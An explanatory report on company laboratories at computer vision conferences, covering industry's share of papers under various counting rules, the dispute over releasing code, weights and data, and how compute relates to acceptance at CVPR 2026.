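# Company research at computer vision conferences and the dispute over releasing code, weights and data

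## Computer vision conferences, company laboratories and what it means to release a result

In June 2026 the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) gave its best paper award to a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and two British universities. The authors had not released their code, and researchers objected. One of them posted on the link aggregator backlist under the headline *No code, no public API, private datasets, Best Paper?*

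Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects they show, how far away those objects are and how they move. Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies run research laboratories in the field, and their staff write or co-write a large share of the papers at its main conferences. A paper describes a result, but producing that result takes code, data and a trained model, and companies sometimes withhold some or all of these. The dispute is over how far others can check the result without them, and how much a conference should ask authors to release.

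### Why computing publishes at conferences

In most sciences, researchers formally publish their findings in journals and use conferences to discuss work in progress. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, advise universities that computing researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, which the field treats as equal or preferable to journals. A CVPR paper is therefore usually the final published version of the work, and researchers get jobs and promotions based on such papers.

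The usual explanation for publishing at conferences rather than in journals is speed. This explanation goes back at least to the Computing Research Association's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, written for university administrators who were used to counting journal articles. The association said that conference papers took seven months to appear in print, while journal articles took one to two years. It also said that conference papers received four or five reviews, compared with two or three for journal articles, and it valued the chance to present work to peers.

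Another passage of the memo is more relevant to the events of 2026. The association wrote that researchers who build systems share them with colleagues "to the greatest extent possible" because most such systems are too complex to explain fully on paper. It therefore wanted anyone judging a researcher's work to know both the system and the publications. This suggests that a short paper with a quick review was good enough partly because colleagues could examine the system itself.

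Speed can't be the only reason American computer scientists shifted from journals to conferences. Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out in *Conferences, Community, and Technology* that physics and neuroscience also move fast but kept their journals, as computer scientists in Europe and Asia did for a long time. Grudin attributed the American shift to word processors and cheap printing. By the early 1980s, authors could produce decent-looking pages themselves. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, then printed far more copies of the proceedings than there were attendees and sold the surplus to libraries and by mail for years afterwards. Conference papers became as lasting and as easy to get as journal articles, so authors had little reason to rewrite them for journals.

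Bouma-Sims (2021), in the undergraduate history thesis *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, tested this account and found it too simple. Bouma-Sims interviewed eight professors who had earned their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. Most remembered conferences as important from the start of their careers, and none mentioned word processing. The sample is small, but printed evidence points the same way. A 1973 issue of the magazine *Computer* was already offering readers old conference proceedings, including a 1967 volume for five dollars. Cheap printing probably sped up a habit that researchers already had.

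### The conferences and who runs them

Computer vision has three leading conferences. CVPR first met in 1983 and now meets every year. The International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) began in 1987 and is held in odd years. TC PAMI's *Conferences* has the full list of meetings for both. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) is held in even years and, according to ECCV, began in Antibes in 1990. Vision researchers also send papers to the three leading general conferences on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples. These are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

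ECCV belongs to the European Computer Vision Association (ECVA), a non-profit in Zurich. The IEEE Computer Society, part of the engineers' association IEEE, and the Computer Vision Foundation, a non-profit, sponsor CVPR and ICCV in equal shares. According to the encyclopedia article *Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition*, the foundation became a sponsor of CVPR in 2012 and makes the papers free to read. The dispute is therefore about access to code, weights and data, not to the text of CVPR papers.

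The Computer Vision Foundation's *Charter and By-Laws of the CVPR ICCV Steering Committee* (2023) gives control of both conferences to a committee with 15 votes. Ten votes go to recent and upcoming general chairs, three to other former general chairs and one to each sponsor. The committee chooses the venue and the lead general chair, who appoints the rest of that year's organisers, including the program chairs, who oversee reviewing. Both sponsors must approve anything that costs money. The charter has no place on the committee for vendors, but researchers employed by companies can evidently serve, since TC PAMI's *CVPR and ICCV Steering Committee* lists one member from Microsoft and one from Wormpex AI Research.

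Everyone else has a say through PAMI-TC, the IEEE's technical community on pattern analysis and machine intelligence (called "TC PAMI" on its own web pages), which holds an open meeting at each conference. Any member can propose a motion beforehand, the community's chair decides whether to put it to a vote, and conference attendees vote on it. According to TC PAMI's *TC Meetings*, a motion that wins a majority goes to the steering committee and future chairs as a recommendation, so a vote on who may win an award, for example, does not change the rules by itself.

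CVPR 2026, in Denver, received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than the year before, and accepted 4,089, about a quarter. (CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) lists 4,072 in one place.) Submissions have more than doubled in five years, according to CVPR (2026). ECCV 2026 was smaller, accepting 2,883 of 10,473 submissions, according to WASP (2026), a Swedish research programme.

CVPR used 25,149 reviewers and 909 area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and decide in groups of three whether to accept each paper. Every paper got at least three reviews, fewer than the four or five that the Computing Research Association cited as an advantage of conferences in 1999. Reviewers with several papers to review by a deadline presumably have little time to run code. The area chairs and program chairs chose 74 of the accepted papers as candidates for best paper, and a small committee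 picked the winners.

### How companies became large publishers

In the early decades of computing, company researchers filled much of the programme at the national conferences. Bouma-Sims suspects that they helped make conferences matter because they cared less than professors did about the prestige of journals. One interviewee, who had spent most of their career in the research laboratory of a large American company, recalled that publishing there came second to helping the business, and that a conference was closer to a marketing event than a place to share essential results. This is one person's memory, but conferences today seem to have a similar mixture of science and publicity.

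Some of the older laboratories had their own journals. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, published articles in its technical journal on UNIX, the ancestor of many current operating systems. These journals were good publicity for their owners, but researchers elsewhere could not publish in them. In 1999 the Computing Research Association wrote that some of the field's best people worked in industrial laboratories, and that academics gained from working with them because companies had the resources to build complicated systems.

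That advantage grew after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet, a neural network for sorting photographs into categories. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which it tunes on examples instead of following rules written by a person. AlexNet did better than other methods at the time on a large collection of images, and the approach, known as deep learning, soon spread throughout computer vision. It needed large amounts of data and compute, or processing power. Companies had far more of both than universities did, and they also had products that could use the results.

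The movement of people shows up in the author lists. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) recorded author affiliations on 14,686 papers from five vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. Authors with only a company affiliation rose from 7% to 17% of the total, and those with both a company and a university affiliation rose from under 1% to 9%. The change was much steeper among the 100 authors most central to the co-authorship network, where the share with an industry affiliation rose from 20% to nearly 60%.

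In the co-authorship network, an author counts as industry after a single paper with a company affiliation. That last figure therefore includes people who kept their university post and worked for a company on the side, as well as students on internships. It does not mean that 60 out of 100 professors left for companies such as Google. Amato and colleagues describe such double appointments as a normal part of computing research. The winning paper at CVPR 2026 also shows how mixed university and company research have become. Its authors are current or former members of an Oxford research group, according to Oxford Engineering's *Oxford Visual Geometry Group researchers awarded Best Paper at CVPR 2026* (2026).

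In this report, a "company paper" has at least one author who gives a company affiliation, and a "company-only" paper has only such authors. A company paper may well include a professor and three doctoral students, but they may be unable to release the code if the company owns it.

### What lies behind a published result

Suppose a paper presents a model that names the bird in a photograph, choosing among 200 species, and reports that it is right 90% of the time. Five things stand behind that number:

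1. The training data are the photographs from which the model learns, each with the name of the species attached.
2. The training code is the program that shows the model these photographs over and over, measures its mistakes and adjusts it to make fewer. It includes settings that a paper can easily leave out, such as the size of each adjustment and the moment to stop.
3. The weights are the numbers that the model has at the end of this process, often many millions of them. Together with some code to run it, they *are* the trained model.
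4. The evaluation code runs the model on photographs that it has not seen before and counts the right answers. It too contains choices, for instance how to crop each picture.
5. The test data are those unseen photographs, with the correct names.

These are the result's artefacts. (The Computing Research Association used the word more loosely, for anything a researcher builds, including chips and robots.) Changing any one of the five may change the 90% to 87% or 93%, even if the paper's text stays the same.

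In a full release the authors publish all five, and an outsider with enough compute can repeat the whole process from the raw photographs to the final score.

Many laboratories release only a model's weights and the code to run them. An ornithologist can then try the model on local birds, and another researcher can build on it without paying for the training. But neither can see which photographs the model was trained on, or whether they included some of the test pictures.

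A company can also keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an interface, usually called an API. The user sends in a photograph and gets back a name. Users can test the model on new pictures for as long as the company offers the same version, but they cannot inspect its inner workings.

Sometimes a company releases only the paper, perhaps with a web page of well-chosen examples. The headline about the 2026 award was a complaint about this last situation, in which there is no code to run, no interface to query and no data to inspect.

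Real releases are often partial, such as training code without weights, or everything except the data. In what follows, a "closed result" is a published result for which at least one artefact needed to check it is not public. The bird model with public weights and secret test photographs would still count as closed, because outsiders could not recompute the 90%.

### Reproduction and independent replication

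People can check the bird paper in two ways. In a reproduction, they run the original code on the original data and see whether they get 90% again. In an independent replication, they write new code from the paper's description and see whether the new model does as well.

A reproduction, which reruns the released code, is easier to interpret than a replication, which uses new code. If a reproduction doesn't give the reported number, something in the release or the paper is wrong. But a reproduction can also repeat the original mistakes. If the evaluation code counts some wrong answers as right, everyone who runs it will get the same inflated score. New code is less likely to contain the same mistake, so a successful replication is stronger evidence that the idea itself works. When a replication fails, the original claim may be false, the paper may have left out a setting that mattered, or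 the new code may contain an error. Without the original code, it is hard to tell which.

Authors do not distinguish the two words consistently. Some swap them, and many use "reproducibility" for both, or just to mean that code is available. Kotseruba and colleagues, however, note that shared code does not guarantee that the results can be reproduced. PAMI-TC's members speak of "re-implementing" a method, which is the first step of an independent replication. In a 2024 motion, recorded in TC PAMI's *List of Approved TC Motions*, they recommended that CVPR reviewers give a good reason before penalizing a paper for not comparing against published work whose code, data or pretrained models are not public. Re-implementing a method is a lot of work for an author who only wants to compare against it.

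When a paper has no public code, outsiders who want to use its method have to reimplement it. Someone apparently outside the original team has begun to do this for D4RT, the winning method at CVPR 2026, and has published the code on PyPI as *d4rt*. The package's page is labelled "wip", for work in progress. Its usage example builds the network and feeds it random numbers in place of video, which tests whether the design runs. To replicate the result, someone would still have to train the network on real video and compare its scores with the paper's.

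## What share of conference papers comes from companies

The more papers companies contribute to, the more their decisions about releasing code and data matter to everyone else. Papers normally print the authors' affiliations under the title, but published figures for companies' share of papers in computer vision alone range from a few per cent to over 40%, mainly because people count in different ways.

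### How to count a company paper

Suppose a small conference accepts ten papers. Four have only university authors. Four are mixed papers, with both university and company authors, and a quarter of the authors on each work for companies. The last two have only company authors.

If one company author is enough to make a company paper, the companies' share is 60%, because the four mixed papers count as well as the two company-only ones. If every author must work for a company, the share is 20%. If each paper is divided among its authors, a mixed paper counts as a quarter of a company paper, and the share is (4 × 0.25 + 2) / 10, or 30%.

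All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 60% is the share of papers that a company had some part in, and so might have a say in releasing. The 20% is the share that companies published without universities. The 30% is probably closest to the companies' share of the work, but only if all authors contribute equally, which they rarely do.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) shows a much wider gap in published papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author worked in industry on 27.65% of the papers, but all the authors did on only 2.68%. A critic of company influence could accurately quote the first figure, and a defender the second.

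Counting every paper that has at least one company author also makes the share rise as teams get bigger. If 10% of researchers work for companies and authors team up at random, the chance that a team of *k* authors includes at least one company researcher is 1 − 0.9^*k*. That chance is 27% for a team of three and 47% for a team of six, even though companies employ 10% of researchers in both cases.

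Researchers don't choose their co-authors at random. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They divided the actual share of papers with both university and company authors by the share that random teams of the same sizes would produce. The ratio stayed well below one in all the main subfields they examined, so university and company researchers still mostly write with colleagues from their own sector. Bigger teams therefore raise the share of company papers by less than the formula suggests, though presumably they still raise it.

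Estimates of the company share depend on how papers with unidentified affiliations are counted. Maganur and Kejriwal collected 44,832 preprints from 2025, and their software could not classify 16,462 of them. Among the rest, 35% had a company author. Counting the unclassified papers as university work would lower the share to 22%. The researchers checked 50 of the unclassified papers by hand and found that 62% were purely academic and 30% had both company and academic authors, which leaves 8% with only company authors. Applying those proportions to all the unclassified papers gives an overall share of about 36%.

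Software can also misread the affiliations it does find. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) sorted 10,772 papers from ICML, CVPR and NeurIPS by searching them for listed academic and company terms. About a tenth contained no term from either list. This method counts a paper by a university and an unlisted start-up as purely academic.

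### Vision conferences from 2010 to 2019

Kotseruba and colleagues still provide the most careful history for computer vision. Their history covers CVPR, ICCV, ECCV, the Asian Conference on Computer Vision and the British Machine Vision Conference.

No database recorded where each author worked at the time of each paper, so the researchers downloaded the papers and ran them through GROBID, a program that extracts titles, names and affiliations. It made many mistakes, such as listing Virginia Tech as a person and splitting some long names into two authors. The researchers compared its output with the conference programmes and used a second program to test whether the authors listed were people. More than half of the papers failed at least one check, and the researchers corrected these by hand. They also manually merged the many spellings of each institution's name.

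Universities, government laboratories and non-profits counted as academia. For-profit businesses counted as industry, as did research institutes funded by companies, such as DeepMind.

Over the decade, 73% of the papers came from academia alone, 23% had both university and company authors, and 4% came from companies alone. The share with any company author rose from under 20% in 2010 to over 40% in 2019. Mixed papers accounted for nearly all of that growth, rising from 15% to 37% of the total, while the company-only share fluctuated between 2% and 6%.

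Larger teams may explain some of that growth. Purely academic papers averaged three authors in 2010 and 4.5 in 2019, when mixed papers averaged six. But team size can't be the main explanation, because the share of authors who worked only for companies also more than doubled. The number of companies publishing at these conferences rose too, from about 20 in 2010 to more than 200 in 2019.

Kotseruba and colleagues ranked institutions by how central they were to the network of joint papers. Microsoft was the only company in the top ten in 2010. By 2019 there were four: Google, Facebook and two Chinese companies, SenseTime and Tencent. Google and Facebook often worked with leading American universities, while Huawei, Tencent and SenseTime worked with large Chinese and Australian ones.

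The study also lists some earlier, rougher counts for ICML. The share of papers with a company author was 20–25% in 2017 by one count and 45% in 2018 by another. A third count, covering ICML and NeurIPS together, was 22% for 2019. Companies' real share surely did not change that much from year to year, so it is risky to read too much into any single year's figure.

### The wider field and the years since 2020

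Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson looked at AI as a whole in a 2023 article in *Science*. They found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They report that other definitions of a company paper give much the same results, probably meaning the upward trend, since the share itself can differ tenfold between definitions. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* presents the article as evidence of a "troubling influence".

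The share of papers from companies seems to have stopped rising at general AI conferences around 2020. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. The share with a company author was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but lower than at its peak between 2018 and 2021. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar pattern at AAAI and IJCAI for papers with both company and academic authors. Their share was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021 and had fallen by 2023.

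Computer vision looks like an exception. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five branches of AI across 106,622 conference papers. Between 2020 and 2024, collaboration with industry increased quickly in computer vision but fell to 11.4% in machine learning.

Companies can publish more papers even as their share falls. Among the preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, the number with a company author roughly tripled, from 3,257 in 2021 to 10,035 in 2025. Their share fell from 38% to 35% over those years because universities added papers even faster.

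In *CVPR'24 in Numbers* (2024), the AI company LatticeFlow found that 39.4% of the 2,719 papers at CVPR 2024 came from universities alone and 27.6% from universities and companies together. In total, companies contributed to "more than 30%" of the papers.

This figure and the 40% for 2019 are not comparable enough to show whether the company share rose or fell. Kotseruba and colleagues classified every institution as either academia or industry. LatticeFlow put research laboratories in a category of their own, and collaborations between these laboratories and universities made up another 18.8% of the papers. LatticeFlow also identified affiliations by automatically matching papers to preprints, and it describes the results as approximate.

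Rankings of institutions depend just as much on the method. LatticeFlow counted papers, while Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2024 Venue Overview* appears to count author entries, so a paper with seven Google authors adds seven to Google's total. It lists 7,145 entries for China alone, far more than the number of papers at the conference. The site's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* and *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* seem to use the same method. The table shows one leading university and three companies.

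| Institution | CVPR 2024, papers | CVPR 2024, author entries | CVPR 2025, author entries | NeurIPS 2025, author entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 88 | 420 | 359 | 859 |
| Google | over 50 | 360 | not in top eight | 550 |
| Meta | 35 | 228 | 275 | not in top eight |
| Tencent | 35 | 209 | 196 | not in top eight |

At CVPR 2024, Google ranked sixth by papers but second by author entries. It had about seven entries for every paper, against five for Tsinghua, so counting authors instead of papers raises its rank. Google's absence from the top eight in 2025 is strange, because its entries would have had to fall by almost half in a year. Perhaps they did, or perhaps the site listed Google DeepMind separately that year.

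Google, which had the most papers of any company at CVPR 2024, took part in about 1.4% of the papers accepted at ICCV 2025. Google Research's *Google at ICCV 2025* (2025) announced 39 accepted papers, and Paper Copilot's *ICCV 2025 Venue Overview* lists 2,698 accepted papers across the conference.

Chinese companies are prominent, but Chinese universities are much more prominent. Tencent had as many papers as Meta at CVPR 2024, and it was the only Chinese company among the top eight institutions at CVPR in both 2024 and 2025. The other Chinese institutions in the top eight were all universities, except for the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2024. At NeurIPS 2025, Google was the only company in the top eight.

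*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) also analysed all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It reports that researchers from Qwen, the model-building team of the Chinese company Alibaba, led one of the three best papers, and that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a company post. The count sensibly records both affiliations, but this makes the boundary between the two sectors harder to draw each year.

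No official ranking of companies establishes their share of papers for 2026. *CVPR 2026 · Paper Explorer* (2026) counts each institution once per paper and describes its rankings as exploratory because the affiliation data are messy.

### Orals and highly cited papers

Companies might contribute to a larger share of the papers that get the most attention. Conferences draw attention to a few accepted papers by choosing them for talks, known as orals, while most authors present a poster. CVPR 2024 had 90 orals, too few to show a modest preference for company work in a single year. If companies contributed to 30% of all accepted papers and the organisers chose orals without regard to affiliation, the share among the orals could still easily fall anywhere between 21% and 39%. Awards go to so few papers that one year's winners are even weaker evidence of companies' general share.

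Kotseruba and colleagues used a much larger sample, mapping 161,514 citations among the papers they studied. They ranked the papers by PageRank, which gives a paper a high score when other high-scoring papers cite it. Companies had a part in 27% of all the papers, 33 of the top 100 by PageRank and five of the ten most cited. Their share was therefore larger near the top, although universities alone still wrote two thirds of the top 100.

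The gap in average citations was larger, with company-only papers receiving 23 each, mixed papers 11 and purely academic papers 10. The advantage therefore belonged almost entirely to the 548 papers that companies wrote alone. In a group that small, a few highly cited papers can change the average considerably, since one paper with 1,000 citations raises it by nearly two. Mixed papers may have been at a disadvantage because more of them were recent and had had less time to collect citations.

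Kotseruba and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the citation gap. One was the availability of code, since researchers are more likely to use and then cite a method if they can download it. The team searched the papers, GitHub and personal web pages and found 2,550 working links to code or data. The share of papers with a link grew at about the same rate whether or not they had company authors, so the team ruled this explanation out. Their totals also support that conclusion, since company-only papers had the most citations but only 13% had links, compared with 17% of academic papers and 20% of mixed ones.

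That is reasonable evidence against the simple idea that companies get cited more because they release more, but code could still affect citations. A company's code might be better maintained or attract more users per release, which a count of links doesn't measure. The search could also have missed older code whose links had died.

The other explanation was that researchers copied references to company papers from one another's bibliographies. For each paper that cited company work, the team checked whether a neighbouring paper in the citation network had also done so. They then shuffled the dates of these citations 100 times and repeated the check. If researchers were copying, the true order should produce more such neighbours than the shuffled ones. The true order produced slightly more between 2012 and 2014 and again after 2017, but not enough to explain the gap. Kotseruba and colleagues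 were left with the possibility that company papers are more important, or that reviewers who work for companies favour them.

A more recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), looked at funding instead of employment in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, including CVPR and ICCV. It counted a paper as industry-funded if a company was thanked for support in its acknowledgements. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 qualified. This is consistent with the higher shares reported elsewhere, because people don't always thank their own employer for their salary.

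The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The study's headline comparison, that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited against 4% of those with other funding, is weaker. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers because the citations each paper needs increase with the index. A group with five times as many papers would therefore get a lower percentage even if its papers were cited just as often.

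Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which they interpret as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is normally the square of the correlation, which here is less than 2%. Funding type therefore seems to predict citations poorly, even if the typical paper with company money is cited more.

Part of the remaining citation advantage may come from the tools companies make. Gnewuch and Ruas mention PyTorch, a software library from Meta that much of the field uses. Researchers who use such a tool cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not it influenced their ideas. Subject matter alone does not seem to explain the gap. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), a study of AI preprints, found that company research still attracted more citations after adjusting for topic. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) repeats a later estimate that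 papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as others.

### Whether companies narrow the range of topics

A field could also come to depend on companies for its choice of problems. If companies hire its graduates and write its most cited papers, other researchers may gradually turn to the problems companies work on.

Kotseruba and colleagues found no sign of a split between academic and company research in computer vision. They analyzed the titles and abstracts with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They settled on 20 topics, such as face recognition, depth estimation and object tracking, and followed each one through the decade. Interest in the topics rose and fell in much the same way in academic and company papers. Trying other numbers of topics made no significant difference.

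*A narrowing of AI research?* found that, in AI generally, company research covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and leaned towards deep learning and the hardware needed to scale it up. The elite American universities that worked most with companies also studied a comparatively narrow range of topics. The study suggests that smaller universities may help keep the field diverse.

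These results conflict less than they seem to. Vision is only one part of AI, and most of it had moved to deep learning by the end of the decade. A researcher who switched from symbolic logic to neural networks would show up in a study of all AI preprints, but not in a study of vision papers. Twenty broad topics are also too coarse to separate a face recognition paper that needs a thousand processors from one that needs a laptop. The similarity between academic and company topics rules out a division of labour between the sectors, but it could still result from companies influencing what the whole field studies.

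Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields and slightly newer work than unfunded papers did. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the average of 5.03 years for unfunded papers.

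The same study describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cited other industry-funded work about 2% more than average. By this measure, though, industry-funded papers were the least insular of the three groups, since papers in the other two cited their own group even more disproportionately.

### What "dominance" can mean

Companies don't write most of the papers under any of the counting rules, so they don't dominate in that sense. Even under the broadest rule, their share of recent vision research is somewhere between 30% and a little over 40%. Control by any one firm is further off still, as Google was on roughly 2% of the papers at CVPR 2024, well behind Tsinghua.

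Companies account for a larger share of the biggest AI models than of conference papers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the ten biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that on 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, companies held the top score, alone or with universities, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Counting joint models as company models raises the benchmark figures. Companies can evidently write a minority of the papers and still build most of the models that everyone else has to compare against, largely because they have more compute.

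Affiliations also can't show who led a mixed paper, so none of the counts above separate papers led by university researchers from those led by company researchers. A doctoral student may have had the idea and spent a summer at a company to use its processors, or a company team may have done nearly all the work and added as an author a professor who advised them.

In the dispute over releasing code, who owns the code and data matters more than who had the idea, and a company may own them even if only one author works for it. The share of papers with any company author is therefore the best available upper limit on the share whose code or data companies could withhold. At CVPR, it is about a third or somewhat more.

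## How computing power affects which papers are accepted

A research group with plenty of computing power can train larger models and run more experiments than other groups. Both rely mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and that researchers use to train most neural networks. Either advantage could help a paper get into CVPR, but there is less evidence for this than one might expect.

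### Larger models and more experiments

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes if they have enough training data. Most vision papers include a table comparing the new method's scores with those of earlier methods, and reviewers notice which method scores highest. A group that can afford to train a model ten times the size of its rivals' may get the highest score even if its new idea adds little.

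Reviewers can also ask for tests at a scale that small groups can't afford. The organisers of the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) try to discourage this through their guidelines, which ask reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute (reproduced in Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*). The organisers accept that some small-scale results will not hold for larger models, but they would rather take that risk than leave the research to a few laboratories.

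Groups with a lot of computing power sometimes build small models. An attendee's newsletter, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), describes Sensor2Sensor, a system from the self-driving car company Waymo that turns ordinary dashcam video into the kind of recording a self-driving car makes. The model has 250 million parameters, which is small by current standards. But Waymo used a lot of compute to train it on 100,000 ten-second driving clips, about 278 hours in all, and few universities could collect those clips.

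More computing power helps even when every model is small, because a group can run more experiments. Suppose each trial of a variation on an idea has an independent 10% chance of producing a gain big enough to publish. The chance of at least one success in *n* trials is then 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 41% for five trials and 98.5% for forty. If each trial occupies four GPUs for a week and the deadline is five weeks away, a group with four GPUs can run five trials, and a group with 32 can run forty.

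The early trials add the most to the chance of success. Going from five trials to ten raises it from 41% to 65%, but going from 35 to 40 adds only about one percentage point. The group with 32 GPUs would therefore do better to stop once it has a good result and start on another paper. Forty trials produce four successes on average, while five produce half a success, so extra compute may do more for the number of papers a group can write than for the chances of any one of them. CVPR limits this by capping submissions at 25 papers per author, a rule that applied in 2026 and continues for 2027.

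Real trials aren't independent, because they share an idea, a dataset and usually most of their code. Suppose half of all ideas are worthless and each trial of the other half has a 20% chance of success. A single trial still succeeds 10% of the time on average. But the chance of at least one success is now 34% with five trials and only 50% with forty, because more compute can't make a worthless idea succeed. However, researchers learn from failed trials, so later ones may have better odds, which favours groups that get results quickly.

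Extra trials can also produce gains that aren't real. If researchers train the same model twice from different random starting points, they get slightly different scores. Suppose these scores typically vary by half a point, and a new method is only as good as the old one. The best of five runs will beat the method's true average by about 0.6 points, and the best of forty by about 1.1. An author who runs forty trials and reports the best one may therefore report a gain that looks publishable but is due only to luck. Other researchers could often discover this by rerunning the training several times, if they had the code and data.

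### The CVPR 2026 Compute Reporting Form

Finding out whether compute helps papers get accepted requires comparing the compute used for accepted and rejected papers, but most conferences do not publish the rejected ones. CVPR 2026 could make this comparison because it required a five-section Compute Reporting Form with every submission. CVPR described the form as a pilot and an "experiment in transparency".

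| Section | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The main hardware the authors used |
| 2 | No | The compute needed to train and test the final model, compared with the strongest earlier method |
| 3 | No | The compute for the whole project, including failed experiments |
| 4 | No | Anonymised logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records experiments as they run |
| 5 | Yes | Confirmation, with space for comments |

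The two required sections take about five minutes. Section 2 adds another 10 to 15, and estimates are acceptable throughout.

CVPR required authors to submit the form but let them decline to disclose their compute because of proprietary constraints, competition, their institution's policies or lack of time, as long as they explained this in the comments. A company could therefore keep the size of its computing cluster secret without breaking the rule, and nobody outside the organising team can tell how many did.

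Reviewers and area chairs did not see the forms. The guidelines say that only a separate Compute Reporting Committee would review them, while a clarification also gives the program chairs access. In both documents, CVPR promised that the data would not influence decisions. According to Hao and colleagues' survey of conference rules, the NeurIPS checklist instead asks authors to state in the paper how much compute each experiment took and whether the full project needed more than the reported experiments. NeurIPS reviewers can see this information, and may hold it against a paper or be impressed by it.

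To keep the forms confidential, CVPR said it would permanently delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference, in early December 2026. Citations take years to build up, so researchers will not be able to use the forms to test whether the papers that used the most compute became the most influential.

According to AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*, three of the committee's six chairs worked at universities and the other three at the bank NatWest, the research firm Kitware and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None came from the big company laboratories. Several chairs, including Emma Strubell, Roy Schwartz and Sasha Luccioni, have written about the energy that AI uses, which may be why so much of the form is about efficiency.

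CVPR offered awards to encourage authors to complete the optional sections. Papers with sections 1 to 3 filled in could receive an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "Compute Gold Star" if they performed well with little compute compared with other papers on similar tasks. The "Compute Transparency Champion" award also required the logs. DECaDE (2026), a research centre at the University of Surrey, announced that it had won this award for the paper TokenTrace, and PolyU's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) reports that a team of six also won one.

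These awards probably skewed the optional data, because authors with an efficient method had more to gain from reporting it in detail than authors who had used thousands of GPUs. The opt-out would have the same effect if companies with large clusters were the most likely to use it. Averages from the forms may therefore be too low, especially for sections 2 and 3.

### What CVPR found

CVPR (2026) promised to present highlights in June and publish a full report afterwards. According to *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, the main finding presented in June was that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count". The newsletter explains that running more experiments raises the chance of finding something that works, which is the argument behind the forty trials above.

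The newsletter gives no figure for the correlation, and "strongly" could mean quite different things. For example, suppose CVPR had accepted 20% of the submissions from the half of authors with fewer GPUs and 31% from the half with more, which would roughly match the actual acceptance rate of a quarter. Authors with more GPUs would have been about one and a half times as likely to be accepted, and with 16,092 submissions the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the correlation between having more GPUs and being accepted would be only about 0.13, where 1 would mean that acceptance depended entirely on GPUs. Other factors would still account for most of the difference between accepted and rejected papers.

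A GPU count can't show that extra experiments are the reason, either. CVPR (2026) told authors to complete the form for the main experiments in their paper, so a group that used eight GPUs for a weekend could give the same answer in section 1 as one that used eight for six months. Testing the newsletter's explanation would require the whole-project figures from section 3, which was optional. The newsletter also points out that nearly all the award-winning papers involved companies. But there were only a few awards, and companies bring staff and data to a project as well as GPUs.

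### Evidence from machine learning and language research

Hao and colleagues studied the same issue in research on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They searched 34,828 accepted papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found 5,889 on foundation models. The conferences were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, COLM and four on language processing. None specialised in vision, and only 5.7% of the papers were mainly about it.

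A language model, GPT-4o mini, extracted the details of each paper's hardware, but only 16.5% of papers gave a number of GPUs. The team also surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers. Where the team had a number from both the paper and its author, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said fewer. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final version or had reported only the setup they used most.

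Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a foundation model learns from broad data, was the only kind of work that used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

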